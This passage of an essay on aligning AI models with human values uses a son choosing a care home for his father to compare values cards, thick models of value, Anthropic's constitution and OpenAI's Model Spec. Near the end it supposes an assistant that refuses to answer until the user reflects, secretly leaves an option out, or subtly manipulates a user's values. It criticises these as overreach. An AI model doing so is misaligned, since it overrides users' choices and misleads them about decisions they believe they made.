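Some of this satisfaction is unsurprising, since people could edit their cards until they liked them. GPT-4 may also have influenced the graph. The researchers told it to write stories in which the change looked like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. This may be one reason the graph contained only one small loop, where people's judgments of which value was wiser went in a circle.

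Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants a mixture of cards, some written for the question they had chosen and some for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. People picked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But a card that suits homework and abortion equally well may be rather general, and the researchers had wanted values that fit particular situations.

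The graph would also be less useful to Colin than his own card because it shows what a sample of Americans consider wise. If most of them put independence above safety, an assistant that followed the graph would serve their values, which Colin might not share. The researchers designed it for training a model that millions of people share, and somebody has to decide which values that model starts with. They had not yet trained a model on it, so the study doesn't show whether the graph leads to better advice. They also point out that people in Nigeria or China might not agree as readily as their American sample did.

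### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) expand this approach into a research programme that also covers companies, markets and governments. They argue for "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what can count as a value, how values are connected and why people hold them, but not of which values people should have. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say.

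They describe several ways to make a model thicker. It could accept only goals that people see as part of living well. It could require a link to real situations, so that Colin's wish to be there when his father is frightened would count if he had acted on it or used it to justify a choice. It could select considerations that still seem good from several points of view. Or it could record when a person sees one value as an improvement on another, perhaps because the new value accounts for something the old one overlooked.

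The main advantage of a thick model is that it makes certain judgments explicit. Suppose an assistant tries to work out what Colin would want if he were fully informed and free of distorting influences. It has to decide whether his guilt about care homes is a distortion or a sign of how much he loves his father. Edelman and colleagues argue that a theory of preferences gives no way to answer such questions, so people who use one have to bring in other ideas about what is good for someone. Colin could see those ideas in a thick model and dispute them.

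One idea is a "value-stewardship" assistant, which would help people with their immediate plans without undermining what they care about. If someone says she wants to live healthily, the assistant might find out that she means enjoying physical activity, and not overwhelm her with advice about cholesterol.

The researchers acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also leave open how to tell whether an assistant is giving someone real moral help or subtly manipulating them. This gap is serious because an assistant that helps Colin discover a "deeper" value has many opportunities to suggest one to him.

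The grammar is also less neutral than it sounds. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a model could exclude acquiring wealth, for example, because it is merely a means to other things. But Schwartz's questionnaire includes wealth as part of power, and some people seem to want it for its own sake, so a model that couldn't record this would make them look nicer than they are.

The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it might seem, because their contributors overlap. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman are also among the main contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment*, as is Tan Zhi-Xuan, first author on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

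### What a good assistant does

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant should follow the standards of its role, as a good nurse or accountant does, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. Companies already do something like this when they train models on human feedback. The people who rate responses usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it for themselves.

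On their account, a good assistant is unsure what a person values and doesn't assume that a preference in one part of life applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know the answer. It recognises that values can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people.

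Such an assistant would give Colin his comparison, along with anything it knew that might change his mind. But the researchers don't say how seriously a request has to conflict with someone's values before the values should take priority. They leave the details of the role for society to decide.

### What the companies have written

For now, the companies that build assistants write most of these standards themselves. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' immediate wants, their deeper goals and "the long-term flourishing of the user", and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who only wants working code doesn't need a lesson in programming.

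This comes closest to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant. Under these guidelines, Claude should compare the three homes, and it might mention carers or ask what Arthur wants. But Anthropic tells Claude to balance these considerations appropriately, which leaves the hardest part to Claude's judgment.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, and not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own. It also tells them not to flatter people or simply agree with them, which should also serve users' long-term interests. This approach is closer to following preferences, or at least the intentions behind them. Neither company uses Schwartz's list.

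Edelman and colleagues classify the Model Spec and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles, as "values-as-text". They object that plain text doesn't explain how its principles fit together. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, telling a model to be "helpful" doesn't specify whether it should provide them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

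They were writing before Anthropic published its 2026 constitution, which is much longer than the early lists of principles and gives reasons for many of its instructions. The reasons answer part of the objection, since a model can use them in cases nobody foresaw. But they don't let anyone check in advance how Claude will weigh Colin's request against his wellbeing, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

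### The father's side

Arthur is the one who would have to move, but he hasn't asked the assistant for anything, and preferences, basic values and values cards would all describe his son Colin. If Colin is kind, serving his values will usually protect Arthur as well. But not every user is kind, so the limit on harming other people can't depend on the user's own values.

Suppose Colin decides on a home and asks the assistant to write to Arthur that he is going there for a fortnight's rest, when the move is permanent. The assistant should decline and offer to help with an honest letter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise say that a good assistant might refuse a request to harm somebody, and might talk a user out of something he wants to do in anger.

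This limit shouldn't cover everything Arthur would dislike. He may hate the idea of a home, but Colin may be exhausted, and Colin's health and marriage matter too. An assistant that refused even to compare homes would be taking Arthur's side in a family argument after hearing only part of it. It could reasonably ask whether Arthur has seen the homes, then compare them.

### Overruling people for their own good

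Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. An assistant risks it whenever it puts a person's values above what that person asks for. Refusing to deceive Arthur isn't paternalism, because the refusal is for Arthur's sake, not Colin's.

Suppose the assistant knows that Colin cares about his father being useful, but Colin asks only which of the three homes is cheapest. The assistant could do any of these things, which become steadily more intrusive:

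1. Name the cheapest home, and add that the second cheapest has a workshop.
2. Ask whether price is all that matters before it answers.
3. Refuse to answer until Colin has thought about what his father needs.
4. Leave the cheapest home out of the comparison without telling him.

The first takes Colin a few seconds, and he can ignore it. The last is the worst, even if the assistant is right about his values, because he would believe he had made a decision that the assistant made for him.

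The assistant has good reasons to stay near the top of this list. It may have misread Colin, just as the chatbot that talked to people for a month often misread them. His values may have changed. Or the request may already reflect them, because a cheaper home might let him pay for his father's care for three years instead of two. Tiberius thinks that discounting someone's current values takes trust and a good deal of knowledge about the person, and an assistant that has mostly helped Colin with emails has little of either. An assistant's mistakes can also spread further, because a friend's odd ideas about what is good for people affect only a few of them, while a company can give the same ideas to millions of users.

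Following the request exactly would also influence Colin, because comparing the homes only on price makes him more likely to choose on price. He might have been glad to hear about the workshop. So the assistant should do what he asks, but it can reasonably consider his values when deciding what to mention.

A stronger intervention would be easier to justify if Colin had asked for it. Suppose he told the assistant in January, "If I try to settle this in the middle of the night, make me wait until morning." If he then writes an email at 2 am accepting a place at the home, the assistant can hold it back because he told it to, without needing a theory of his values. It should still tell him why it is waiting, and send the email if he says the home will give the place to someone else at nine.
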